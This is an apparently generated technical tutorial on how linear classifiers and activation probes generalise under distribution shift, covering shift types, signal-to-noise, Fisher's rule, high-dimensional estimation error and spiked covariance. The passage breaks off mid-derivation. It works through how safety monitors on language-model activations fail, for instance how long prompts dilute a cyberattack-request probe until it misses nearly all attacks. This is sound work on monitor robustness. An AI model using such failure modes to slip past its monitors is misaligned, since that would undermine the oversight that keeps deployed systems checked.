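# How classifiers trained on high-dimensional features generalise under distribution shift

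## Linear classifiers, covariance and the three ways a shift causes errors

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an example from its measurements, which are called features. A spam filter, for instance, takes word counts and returns "spam" or "not spam". Training fits the rule to labelled examples so that it can label new ones.

Textbook theory assumes that the training examples and the examples in later use come from the same probability distribution, but often they do not. The training examples come from the source distribution, the later examples come from the target distribution, and any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues give the example of an email filter built on one kind of spam, which may fail on spam of a different form. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021),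 in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, call such natural shifts "the rule, not the exception".

Many distribution shifts don't reduce a classifier's accuracy, but some reduce it to chance level or below. For linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, one can work out by hand which shifts are harmful.

### A score and a threshold

Suppose each example has p features, x = (x₁, …, x_p). A linear classifier has one weight for each feature and adds up the products:

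s = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_p x_p

The classifier returns the positive label when the score s exceeds a threshold τ, and the negative label otherwise. Geometrically, w is a direction in p-dimensional space, the score measures how far along that direction an example lies, and the threshold sets a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction. It helps to consider w and τ separately because a shift can make one unsuitable while the other still works.

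The recurring example here is a classifier applied to the internal values of a language model. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer of its network turns each token into a list of numbers called activations, often thousands of them. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that uses activations as its features. A monitor is any classifier that runs while a system is in use and flags concerning inputs or outputs.

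In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report the research behind probes that Google DeepMind now runs as monitors. Their probes take activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and score each prompt for whether it asks for help with a cyberattack. The simplest design computes w·x for every token and averages the results, which is equivalent to applying w to the average activation. Such a monitor is attractive because the model computes its activations anyway, so only the probe itself adds computation. A score above τ triggers a countermeasure. To set τ, the researchers used separate validation prompts and minimised a weighted error that counted the rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks.

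The shift in this case was in prompt length. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so most of the probes were trained only on short prompts, but a prompt to Gemini can be up to about a million tokens long. A linear probe that missed 13.69% of short attack prompts missed 99.13% of long ones.

### Covariate, concept and label shift

The joint distribution of the features X and the label Y can be factorised as P(Y|X)P(X) or as P(X|Y)P(Y), and the standard terms for types of shift depend on which factor changes. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) proposed these definitions in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* because the literature they reviewed defined the terms inconsistently. One earlier paper had defined covariate shift by a change in P(Y|X), while others required P(Y|X) to stay the same.

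Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Moving from short prompts to long ones is an example, assuming a request for help with an attack still counts as one no matter how much source code surrounds it.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). For example, a company might classify requests to scan a network for weaknesses as harmful, then later decide to permit them. Users send the same prompts as before, but the correct label for some has changed.

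Label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, attacks might make up half of the training set but only one in a hundred live requests, while attacks and harmless requests each look the same as they did in training.

Covariate shift can raise the error rate of even the best possible classifier. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate this kind of shift with a single feature whose source values cluster around −2 and +2, with variance 0.5 in each cluster. The probability of the positive label climbs steeply from near 0 to near 1 as the feature passes zero. In the target data, the clusters are centred at −1 and +1, and the relation between feature and label is unchanged. Splitting at zero is still the best rule, but more examples now fall near zero, where the label is inherently uncertain, so the error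 rises from about 0.5% to about 6% (calculated here from their figures, not reported in the paper).

Moreno-Torres and colleagues also tie the terms to causes. They write that in credit-card fraud a user's behaviour determines the label, so covariate shift is the natural concern. Label shift is the natural concern in medicine, where the disease produces the symptoms. For a monitor of harmful requests, either causal direction is plausible, because an annotator labels the text after reading it, but someone's intention produced the text. The definitions by factors don't depend on the causal direction, and it is safer to use them without assuming one.

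*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) notes that research has concentrated on covariate and label shift. Researchers have good reason to avoid concept shift, because no learning method can be robust to arbitrary changes in what the labels mean. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) makes this point and identifies concept shift as the hardest case.

Covariate and concept shift are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Saying that P(Y|X) is the same on source and target requires a value of the source P(Y|X) at every x that occurs on the target. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that this value is arbitrary wherever the source distribution puts no probability, which makes the usual measure of concept shift arbitrary too, and impossible to estimate from data. For example, if a classifier is trained only on short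 prompts and then given one of 900,000 tokens, calling the shift "covariate" assumes something about how people would have labelled such long prompts, which the training data cannot confirm. Chen and Xia instead pair source examples with nearby target examples and compare the labels within each pair. They find the pairs using optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement of probability.

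A second difficulty is that the type of a shift can depend on which features one examines. Label shift remains label shift under any transformation of the features, because if the distribution of X within each class stays the same, so does the distribution of anything computed from X. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows by examples and by proof that covariate shift may not remain covariate shift after a transformation. This matters for probes because their features are already a transformation of the text, and their score combines thousands of those features into one number. A shift that is purely covariate in the prompts may therefore change the relation between score and label.

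The three names describe where a shift comes from, but knowing the name is not enough to predict how the shift will affect a given classifier. The error rates depend on the distribution of scores within each class, which follows from P(X|Y). Covariate shift generally changes P(X|Y), even though it leaves P(Y|X) unchanged.

### Means, covariance and the signal-to-noise ratio

Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean feature vectors of the positive and negative classes, and let δ = μ₁ − μ₀. Because the score is a weighted sum of the features, its mean is w·μ₁ for the positive class and w·μ₀ for the negative class, and these means differ by w·δ.

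How well this gap separates the classes depends on how widely the scores scatter around each mean. The variance of a feature is its average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two features is positive when they tend to be high together, negative when one tends to be high while the other is low, and zero when they are uncorrelated. A covariance matrix has the features' variances on its diagonal and their covariances everywhere else. Throughout, Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes the scatter among examples that share a label. If the two classes scatter differently, Σ is the average of their two matrices. Pooling all the examples regardless of label would count the difference between the class means, δ, as noise. If the classes are equally common, the pooled covariance matrix is Σ + ¼δδᵀ, where the second term comes from that difference.

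For two features with variances a and b and covariance c, the variance of the score is w₁²a + w₂²b + 2w₁w₂c. The formula follows the same pattern for any number of features and can be written in matrix form as wᵀΣw.

The eigenvectors of Σ make this expression easier to picture. They are p perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_p along which the data vary without correlation, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along vᵢ. In these terms

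wᵀΣw = λ₁(w·v₁)² + λ₂(w·v₂)² + … + λ_p(w·v_p)²

Each direction contributes its variance times the squared weight that the classifier places on it. On the source, a direction along which the data hardly vary therefore adds almost nothing to the sum, even when its weight is large. Tripuraneni and colleagues measure the target variance along each source eigenvector vᵢ as rᵢ = vᵢᵀΣ*vᵢ, where Σ* is the target covariance. (They study regression, where there are no classes, so their matrices describe all the inputs at once.) Where rᵢ is far above the source variance λᵢ, a weight that was harmless on the source adds a good deal of noise on the target.

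The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) divides the gap between the mean scores by the within-class standard deviation of the scores:

SNR = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw)

The most common summary of a classifier's quality is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. A value of 1 means that every positive example outscores every negative one, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that negative examples tend to outscore positive ones.

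Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, set out the textbook derivation. Draw one positive and one negative example independently and subtract the negative score from the positive. The difference has mean w·δ. Variances of independent quantities add, so its variance is 2wᵀΣw. If the scores in each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the difference does too, and the probability that it exceeds zero is

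AUROC = Φ( w·δ / √(2wᵀΣw) ) = Φ(SNR/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. An SNR of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76, an SNR of 2 gives 0.92, and an SNR of 3 gives 0.98. The formula does not even require the two classes to have equal variances, since only the sum of the two enters it; error rates at a particular threshold do depend on each variance separately.

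The Gaussian assumption applies only to the scores, so the individual features can have any distribution. A weighted sum of many features tends towards a Gaussian even when the features are far from Gaussian. Ying and colleagues found that most score distributions on activations from Llama and Qwen models were close to Gaussian, with some clear exceptions.

### The Fisher direction

Which w gives the highest SNR? Multiplying w by a positive constant changes nothing, so only its direction counts. The trick is to stretch and squeeze the feature space until the noise is equally large in every direction. Put u = Σ^(1/2)w and q = Σ^(−1/2)δ. Then w·δ = u·q and wᵀΣw = |u|², and the ratio becomes

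SNR = u·q / |u| = |q| cos θ

with θ the angle between u and q. The maximum comes at θ = 0, where u points along q. Translated back into the original features, that means

w = Σ⁻¹δ, with SNR = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

This is the Fisher direction, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, who introduced the method in 1936. When the features are uncorrelated, each feature's weight is its class difference divided by its variance. A feature with a tiny class difference can therefore get a large weight if it varies very little within a class. Many people who build probes skip the inverse covariance and use w = δ, the difference of means. This has a lower SNR than the Fisher direction unless δ is an eigenvector of Σ, as it always is when all the eigenvalues are equal. In that case the two directions are the same.

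A linear classifier that exploits the correlation between features can also do worse when that correlation changes. Suppose two features each have variance 1 within a class, and the classes differ by 2 on the first feature and not at all on the second. Feature 1 alone gives an AUROC of 0.92. If the two features have a correlation of 0.8, the Fisher direction is proportional to (1, −0.8), and its AUROC is 0.99. Feature 2 carries no information about the class by itself, but it is correlated with the noise in feature 1, so subtracting it cancels much of that noise. On a target where the two features are uncorrelated, the same weights give an AUROC of 0.87, which is worse than ignoring feature 2.

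A classifier that is best in the Fisher sense is therefore best for one particular δ and Σ. In practice, both are estimated from a finite number of training examples, which adds further error.

### Three routes to failure

If w and τ are fixed and the two classes' scores are Gaussian with equal variance, the error rate within each class depends only on the gap w·δ, the variance wᵀΣw, and where the scores lie relative to τ. A shift that raises either error rate must change at least one of these.

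The shift may change the class difference δ. If w·δ shrinks, the SNR shrinks in proportion; if w·δ changes sign, the classifier ranks positives below negatives. The sign changes when w relies on a feature that correlated with the label only in the source data. Shrinkage can come from dilution in a probe that averages over tokens, where a harmful request that fills one hundredth of a long prompt contributes about one hundredth of what it would on its own. Kramár and colleagues designed some of their alternative probes to prevent this.

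A shift may also spread the scores more widely, even if the class means stay the same. The score variance, wᵀΣw, can grow because the target data vary more along a direction that w weights, or because a correlation that used to cancel noise has disappeared.

The remaining possibility is an offset, which moves every score by the same amount. The ranking of the examples stays the same, so AUROC does not change. But the scores move relative to the threshold τ, so the number of errors can change a great deal.

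As a numerical example, a classifier uses two features, with weights w = (1, 1) and threshold τ = 0. On feature 1 the positive class has mean +1 and the negative class −1; on feature 2 both have mean 0. Within each class the features are uncorrelated, with variance 1 for feature 1 and 0.01 for feature 2. Then δ = (2, 0), so w·δ = 2, and wᵀΣw = 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. The SNR is 2/√1.01 ≈ 1.99 and the AUROC is Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92. Negative examples have a mean score of −1 and a standard deviation of about 1, so about 16% of them score above zero.

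| Distribution | w·δ | wᵀΣw | SNR | AUROC | False positives at τ = 0 | Missed positives at τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 2 | 1.01 | 1.99 | 0.92 | 16% | 16% |
| Class means on feature 1 move to ±0.5 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 31% | 31% |
| Class means on feature 1 swap | −2 | 1.01 | −1.99 | 0.08 | 84% | 84% |
| Variance of feature 2 rises to 9 | 2 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 38% | 38% |
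| Feature 2 moves by +1 for everyone | 2 | 1.01 | 1.99 | 0.92 | 50% | 2% |

When the variance of feature 2 rises to 9, the AUROC falls to 0.67, although the classes themselves have not changed. Moving the threshold does not help, because zero is still the best threshold when the classes are equally common, and it gives a 38% error rate. The offset, by contrast, leaves the AUROC at 0.92. Half of all negative examples now score above the threshold, but raising τ from 0 to 1 restores the original error rates. If the proportion of positives has not changed, one can find this correction without labels, because the mean score has risen by 1.

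Evaluating a monitor by AUROC alone misses the offset completely. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), which tests probes for harmful requests, warns that ranking does not determine how many requests a threshold misclassifies. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fitted a probe and a threshold on each of 20 domains and tried each pair on every other domain. AUROC fell only from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains, so the direction transferred. But thresholds set to give 5% false positives gave a median of 7% on other domains and 26–31% at the 95th percentile. Changes in the spread of the scores could account for some of that increase, but since AUROC was nearly constant, the scores more likely shifted relative to the threshold.

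An offset is guaranteed to leave AUROC unchanged only if it is the same for every example. Suppose that in the two-feature example only half of the target examples move, by +4, and that this half contains as many positives as negatives. The AUROC within each half is still 0.92, but over the whole target it is 0.73, because negatives that moved now outscore many of the positives that didn't. An offset applied to only some examples therefore adds variance across the whole population. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) treats the related problem of comparing two classifiers when the mix of groups changes. If each classifier's scores have the same distribution in every group, then a classifier whose AUROC is at least as high within every group stays at least as good under any mix. If the distributions differ between groups, the pooled comparison can depend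 on both the mix and how well each classifier separates the classes within a group.

Label shift changes the proportion of positives but leaves δ, Σ and the position of each class's scores alone, so it fits none of the three routes. AUROC, the false-positive rate and the rate of missed positives all stay the same, but the share of flagged examples that are truly positive changes. In the source row of the table, where the classes are equally common, that share is 84%. If positives make up one example in a hundred, it is 5%. Minimising the total number of errors at the new proportion would mean raising τ to about 2.3, where the classifier flags hardly anything and catches about 9% of the positives. Few people who run a monitor would want that, so the choice of τ has to reflect how harmful each kind of error is. AUROC cannot guide this choice because, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*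 (2025) points out, it gives no way to specify the expected proportion of positives and the harm from each kind of error independently.

In the same example, the Fisher direction on the source is (1, 0), which ignores feature 2. Its source AUROC is 0.921, against 0.920 for w = (1, 1). Feature 2 varies so little on the source that its weight scarcely affects any score, so a test on a few hundred source examples could easily fail to tell the two classifiers apart. On the target where feature 2 has variance 9, (1, 0) still gives 0.92 but (1, 1) gives 0.67. The source data contain almost no evidence against the weight on feature 2 that causes errors on this target. Whether training produces such weights depends on the number of features per training example.

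## How the number of features per training example limits a classifier

Errors in the estimated class means and covariance can ruin a classifier even without distribution shift, so we first assume that the source and target distributions are the same.

The size of the estimation error depends on γ = p/n, the number of features per training example. A probe with 8,192 features and 2,048 training examples has γ = 4. The proportional limit, in which p and n both grow while p/n tends to a fixed γ, describes such a probe better than textbook theory, which holds p fixed as n grows, so that γ goes to zero and the estimates become exact. Estimation error remains in the proportional limit, but it becomes predictable because it is the sum of many small independent errors and barely varies from one training set to the next.

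### The accuracy of the difference of means

Take two equally common classes with Gaussian features and means +μ and −μ. Within each class the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the covariance is the identity matrix and the Fisher direction is μ itself. To estimate it, flip the sign of every negative training example, so that all n examples have mean μ, and take the average. The result is half the difference of the two estimated class means:

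w = μ + ε

The error ε has p independent components, each with variance 1/n, so its squared length is close to p/n = γ. Hardly any of this error lies along μ, because μ is only one direction among p. In the proportional limit, therefore, w·μ tends to ‖μ‖² and ‖w‖² tends to ‖μ‖² + γ.

A new positive example has a mean score of w·μ and a standard deviation of |w|, and the threshold is zero. The classifier's accuracy on new data is then

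accuracy = Φ( ‖μ‖² / √(‖μ‖² + γ) )

The number of examples enters only through γ. If someone doubles both n and p and the new features carry no signal, the accuracy stays where it was. (Features that do carry signal increase ‖μ‖, which may or may not make up for the larger γ.)

When ‖μ‖ = 2 and γ is close to zero, the accuracy is 97.7%, the highest any classifier can reach on these classes. It falls to 92% at γ = 4, where w makes an angle of 45° with the true direction, and to 84% at γ = 12, where the angle is 60°.

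Accuracy on the training data instead rises as γ grows. Each training example makes up 1/n of w, which adds |x|²/n ≈ γ to its own score in the correct direction. The training accuracy is Φ(√(‖μ‖² + γ)). At γ = 12 this is above 99.99%, even though the same classifier gets one new example in six wrong.

The threshold of a linear rule is much easier to learn than its direction. Girard (2008), in *High dimensional gaussian classification*, split the rule's excess error into a part due to the threshold and a part due to the direction. Estimating the threshold from n′ held-out examples gives a bound on the threshold part that shrinks at the rate 1/√n′, however many features there are. With many features, the difficulty is in keeping the angle between the learned and true directions small.

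### Estimating the covariance as well

Fisher's rule multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the estimated covariance. In this example the true covariance is the identity, so this step doesn't help, and it makes the classifier much worse. The true eigenvalues all equal 1, but the eigenvalues of the sample covariance spread between (1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)². At γ = 0.5 they run from about 0.09 to 2.9. Inverting the matrix therefore gives up to about twelve times the correct weight to directions in which the training examples varied little.

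In the limit, the inverse eigenvalues average 1/(1 − γ) and their squares average 1/(1 − γ)³. The first average multiplies the gap between the class scores and the second multiplies their variance. Dividing the first by the square root of the second leaves a factor of √(1 − γ):

accuracy = Φ( √(1 − γ) · ‖μ‖² / √(‖μ‖² + γ) )

At γ = 1 the factor is zero and the classifier performs at chance. When γ is above 1, the sample covariance has no inverse. The usual substitute is the pseudo-inverse, which gives no weight to directions in which the training examples do not vary. The factor then becomes √(γ − 1)/γ, which is at most 1/2.

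The table gives the accuracies for ‖μ‖ = 2, calculated from these formulas.

| γ | Training examples if p = 8,192 | Difference of means, training data | Difference of means, new data | Fisher's rule, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81,920 | 97.9% | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| 0.5 | 16,384 | 98.3% | 97.0% | 90.9% |
| 1 | 8,192 | 98.7% | 96.3% | 50% |
| 2 | 4,096 | 99.3% | 94.9% | 79.3% |
| 4 | 2,048 | 99.8% | 92.1% | 73.0% |
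| 12 | 683 | >99.99% | 84.1% | 60.9% |

In the last column, halving the training set from 8,192 examples to 4,096 unexpectedly raises the accuracy from 50% to 79%. The error peaks near γ = 1 for many methods that fit their training data without a penalty.

Dobriban and Wager (2018), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, obtain both formulas as special cases of a general theorem. They trace the first to Raudys in 1967 and the second to Deev and Raudys in the early 1970s. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *High Dimensional Binary Classification under Label Shift*, give the same limit for Fisher's rule below γ = 1 and the pseudo-inverse version above it. Their simulations follow the curve with only 200 training examples.

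The identity covariance is the least favourable case for Fisher's rule. Dobriban and Wager also treat unequal eigenvalues, on the assumption that the class difference is random and spread evenly over the features. Let T be an eigenvalue of the true covariance picked at random and E an average over such picks. The accuracy is Φ(Θ), with

Θ = ‖μ‖² / √(‖μ‖² E[T] + γ E[T²]) for the difference of means,

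Θ = √(1 − γ) · ‖μ‖² E[1/T] / √(‖μ‖² E[1/T] + γ) for Fisher's rule.

Suppose half the directions have variance 0.2 and half have variance 1.8, again with ‖μ‖ = 2. The low-variance directions separate the classes very well, and Fisher's rule can give them more weight. At γ = 0.5 its accuracy is 98.9%, against 96.6% for the difference of means. The two rules are equally accurate at about γ = 0.7, and by γ = 0.9 Fisher's rule falls to 84%, while the difference of means stays at 96%. So the covariance is worth estimating when the eigenvalues differ a lot and there are clearly more examples than features, but otherwise the difference of means is safer.

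### How many random labels a linear classifier can fit

For γ = 12 in the table, near-perfect training accuracy was uninformative. A result that Thomas Cover proved in 1965 shows this without assuming Gaussian features. It gives the probability that some linear classifier gets all n training labels right when each label is chosen by a coin toss.

Cover counted the labellings of n points that a flat boundary through the origin can produce. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) sets out his argument. Add one point to n points whose count C(n, p) is known. Each labelling that already worked extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if the boundary can pass through the new point, and a boundary with that constraint has one dimension fewer to work with. Therefore C(n+1, p) = C(n, p) + C(n, p−1), and solving this recursion gives the formula that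 *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states:

C(n, p) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose p−1) ]

The only condition is that the points are in general position, meaning that no p of them are linearly dependent.

Dividing the number of labellings that a linear classifier can fit by the total, 2ⁿ, gives the probability that it can fit a random labelling. This equals the probability of getting at most p − 1 heads in n − 1 fair coin tosses. It is 1 when n ≤ p and exactly one half when n = 2p. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) notes that if random points arrive one by one, a linear classifier can fit 2p of them on average before it fails.

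The change from success to failure is abrupt. *McCulloch-Pitts brains and pseudorandom functions* (2016) gives a probability of failure that is exponentially small in the dimension when the number of points is a fixed fraction below 2p, and *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that the probability of success is exponentially small a fixed fraction above. For a probe on 8,192 features, the coin-toss formula gives a 99.9% chance of fitting 16,000 meaningless labels perfectly and about a one-in-a-million chance of fitting 17,000. (A movable threshold adds one dimension, which hardly matters here.)

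Hence a probe with γ above one half will usually fit its training set perfectly, whether or not the activations contain information about the label. Only testing on held-out examples can show whether they do. Real labels are, if anything, easier to separate than random ones. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training examples were linearly separable in six datasets, using activations from 28 layers for each, and found perfect separation in 152 of the 168 cases. They treat this count as a diagnostic because fitting often produced convergence warnings.

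Logistic regression, the most common way to train a probe, also has no finite best weights when the training data are separable. It turns the score into a probability and chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable. If some w separates the training set, 2w makes the labels more probable than w does, and 3w makes them more probable still, so scaling up the weights always improves the fit. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) restates Cover's result as a condition on these weights. When the labels are independent of the features, finite best weights exist only when γ is below 1/2.

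### What a ridge penalty does

A ridge penalty adds a cost on the squared size of the weights, with strength λ, so finite best weights always exist. Its counterpart in Fisher's rule adds λ to every eigenvalue of the estimated covariance before inverting:

w = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ δ̂

Here Σ̂ is the estimated covariance and δ̂ is the estimated difference of means. This method, called regularised discriminant analysis, is Fisher's rule when λ is near zero, but as λ becomes very large the covariance stops affecting the direction of w, which then points along δ̂. Intermediate values of λ correct for the large eigenvalues of Σ̂, which are estimated fairly well, and make little correction for the small ones.

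Dobriban and Wager derive the exact accuracy in the proportional limit for any λ. It is Φ(Θ), with

Θ = ‖μ‖² τ / √(‖μ‖² η + ξ)

τ = λmv, η = (v − λv′)/γ, ξ = v′/v² − 1

The numerator is the gap between the class scores. In the denominator, the term with η is the score variance due to the true class difference, and ξ is the variance due to errors in the estimated means. All three come from the eigenvalues ℓ of the sample covariance. Here m is the average of 1/(ℓ + λ), and v = γm + (1 − γ)/λ. The expression for v′ is the same, but with the average of 1/(ℓ + λ)² in place of m and λ² in place of λ. Only ‖μ‖ requires labels.

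When the true covariance is the identity, Θ splits into separate factors for the errors in the means and in the covariance. The covariance factor has a simple closed form at γ = 1, where Fisher's rule is at chance. With ‖μ‖ = 2, it gives an accuracy of 78% for λ = 0.01, 89% for λ = 0.1 and 95% for λ = 1, close to the 96% of the difference of means. A penalty of one hundredth of the features' variance therefore closes more than half of the accuracy gap between Fisher's rule and the difference of means.

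Too large a penalty can also reduce accuracy. Dobriban and Wager simulated 500 examples with 500 features whose correlation decays with distance, as in a time series. When neighbouring features were strongly correlated, the best possible classifier was very accurate, but Fisher's rule did poorly both without a penalty and with one so heavy that the rule effectively ignored the correlations. Only a small positive λ did well. They also prove that a penalty is still needed when the signal is very strong. As ‖μ‖ grows, the best λ tends to a value that depends on the eigenvalues and on γ, and the learned direction never lines up with the true one.

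A problem's difficulty depends on all the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest is a bad guide to it. In one comparison, the researchers chose two covariance matrices with similar ratios and scaled the class means so that the best possible error was 1% in both. One problem was still much harder than the other for regularised discriminant analysis. Their theorem requires all eigenvalues to stay between fixed bounds as p grows, which excludes covariances with a few dominant directions, or spikes, whose strength keeps increasing.

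Logistic regression has no such explicit formula, but a similar analysis exists. Gao and colleagues study ridge logistic probes on Gaussian features and reduce the problem to three equations in three unknowns. The solution gives the length ᾱ of the part of w along the true direction and the length σ̄ of the part perpendicular to it. For a given strength of signal, accuracy depends only on the ratio ᾱ/σ̄. The stability of the direction also depends only on this ratio. Two probes trained on independent samples have a cosine similarity of about ᾱ²/(ᾱ² + σ̄²), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular ones. For the difference of means, the cosine similarity is about ‖μ‖²/(‖μ‖² + γ). Two good probes for the same concept can therefore point in quite different directions. For example, two difference-of-means classifiers with ‖μ‖ = 2 and γ = 4 are each 92% accurate, but their cosine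 similarity is only 0.5.

Their method, RAPTOR, chooses λ separately for each layer by accuracy on validation data. They tested it on six language models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and on six datasets covering topics including sentiment, factual truth, hate speech and sarcasm. At the best layer, RAPTOR's average accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 86.4% for xRFM (a more elaborate non-linear method), 83.6% for logistic regression with a fixed, weak penalty, and 82.7% for the difference of means. Averaged over all layers, RAPTOR led the fixed penalty by 3.5 points and the difference of means by 7.2.

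On real activations, the difference of means performs worst of these methods, although it was the best choice in the identity-covariance example. This is probably because the eigenvalues are unequal, which hurts it through the E[T²] term. The comparison also put it at a slight disadvantage, because its threshold was set at the midpoint of the two class means without tuning.

The stability test covered three of the models, which gives 18 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers refitted the probe 20 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the training examples, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting directions. The median similarity across the 18 combinations was 0.90 for RAPTOR and 0.81 for the fixed penalty. The difference of means was more stable than either.

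These similarities are much higher than they would be for probes fitted to separate samples, because any two of the refitted probes share about 80% of their examples. In the Gaussian example with ‖μ‖ = 2 and γ = 12, the same procedure applied to the difference of means would give a similarity of 0.84, while two separate samples of the same size would give 0.21. The test is good for ranking methods, but it doesn't establish that a probe has found the true direction.

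Gao and colleagues also tested the effect of γ using real activations. They trained probes on random subsets of the data and compared the probes' accuracies with a predictor based on their theory. The median correlation was 0.90 across 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. They conclude that the ratio n/p matters more than n itself, but the experiment doesn't establish this because it varied n while keeping p fixed within each combination. Any predictor that rises with n would correlate well with accuracy here. Separating the effect of n/p from that of n would require varying p too.

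### When to discard data from the larger class

Label shift does not change the Fisher direction, but the class proportions in the training set still affect how well we can estimate it. Suppose harmful requests are rare in the training data and the test data are balanced. A common remedy is to discard harmless examples until the training set is balanced too. This makes the training set smaller and so raises γ.

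Cheng and colleagues calculate the exact error of Fisher's rule in this situation. Let n₀ be the size of the smaller class, n₁ the size of the larger one, and γ₀ = p/n₀. They hold γ₀ fixed, increase n₁ from n₀ upwards, and find three phases:

- If γ₀ is below 2, extra majority examples first reduce the error slightly and then increase it.
- If γ₀ lies between 2 and a second value γ_b, extra majority examples first increase the error and then reduce it.
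- If γ₀ is somewhat above γ_b, the error falls, rises and falls again.

The peak at γ = 1 accounts for most of this. A balanced set has γ = γ₀/2, so γ₀ = 2 puts it on the peak. With γ₀ = 2.5, the balanced set starts at γ = 1.25, and adding majority examples moves it towards the peak. If the class means are 3 standard deviations apart (an SNR of 3 for the best classifier), the error rises from about 32% for the balanced set to 50% at 1.5 majority examples per minority example, then falls below 20% at ten to one. Discarding majority examples to balance the set therefore helps when the full set is near the peak, but does harm when it is well past it. The second transition, γ_b, is twice the value of γ at which the balanced error curve has its local minimum in the region γ > 1. It depends on the SNR and is about 3.4 for an SNR of 3.

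With extreme imbalance the error tends to 50% for every γ₀, because Cheng and colleagues set the threshold by the class proportions in the training set. As n₁/n₀ grows, their classifier ends up assigning everything to the larger class. The error in its direction stays finite, however, and the extra data improve the direction. When γ is well below 1, it is therefore better to keep the data and correct the threshold than to discard majority examples. For example, with γ₀ = 0.5 and an SNR of 3, discarding majority examples until the classes are balanced gives an error of 10.9%. Keeping ten majority examples for each minority one gives 13.5% with their threshold, but 7.7% with a threshold that gives both classes the same error rate. (These figures follow the limits in their proof; the theorem as printed has one sign reversed.)

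A ridge penalty removes most of the remaining reason to discard majority examples. With λ = 1, the peak at γ = 1 and the three phases disappear, and extra majority examples first reduce the error and then increase it for every value of γ₀. A penalty of λ = 0.0001 is too weak to remove the peak or the three phases.

Cheng and colleagues also trained small neural networks to tell handwritten 3s from 8s and pictures of horses from deer. As they added majority examples, the error fell until the ratio of majority to minority examples reached about 3 to 1 for the digits and 1.5 to 1 for the animals, and then it rose. They interpreted this pattern as the third phase because the networks were overparameterised. However, Fisher's rule with a strong penalty produces a curve of the same shape, and the networks' error did not show the final fall that would distinguish the third phase.

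## Spiked covariance and the threshold for learning a direction

Fisher's rule fails near γ = 1 because it relies on every eigenvalue of the sample covariance. If only a few directions have unusual variance, a classifier can estimate those directions and assume equal variance in all the others. Whether it can find these directions from the training data depends on their variance and on γ.

### The spiked model and the bulk

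The spiked covariance model adds a few strong directions, or spikes, to an identity covariance:

Σ = I + θ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + … + θ_r v_r v_rᵀ

The v's are perpendicular unit vectors. The features have variance 1 + θⱼ along vⱼ and variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to the spikes, so θⱼ is the excess variance of spike j. The number of spikes, r, stays fixed as p grows. (If the background variance is not 1, one can rescale the features first.)

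Under this model, each example is the sum of its class mean, a few random factors that each move it along one vⱼ, and independent noise in every feature. In language model activations, the factors might be the topic or language of the text. Huang (2019), in *Large dimensional analysis of general margin based classification methods*, justifies the model in the usual way, which is that only a few components of high-dimensional data typically matter scientifically and the rest can be treated as background noise. Real covariances are rarely this simple, and whether those of activations come close has to be tested.

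When there are no spikes, the sample eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law in the proportional limit. This law has density

f(x) = √((x₊ − x)(x − x₋)) / (2πγx), between x₋ = (1 − √γ)² and x₊ = (1 + √γ)²

When γ is above 1, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues are also exactly zero, because n examples can vary in at most n directions. At γ = 4, three quarters of the eigenvalues are zero and the rest lie between 1 and 9, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. These eigenvalues are called the bulk. Adding a few spikes doesn't change the bulk's shape, because r eigenvalues out of p are a negligible fraction.

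### When the leading eigenvector finds the spike

Take a single spike of strength θ, and rotate the features so that it lies along the first one. That feature has variance 1 + θ, but in a finite sample it also has chance correlations with all the others. These correlations push the largest eigenvalue up. An eigenvalue ℓ above the bulk must satisfy

ℓ = (1 + θ)(1 + γT(ℓ))

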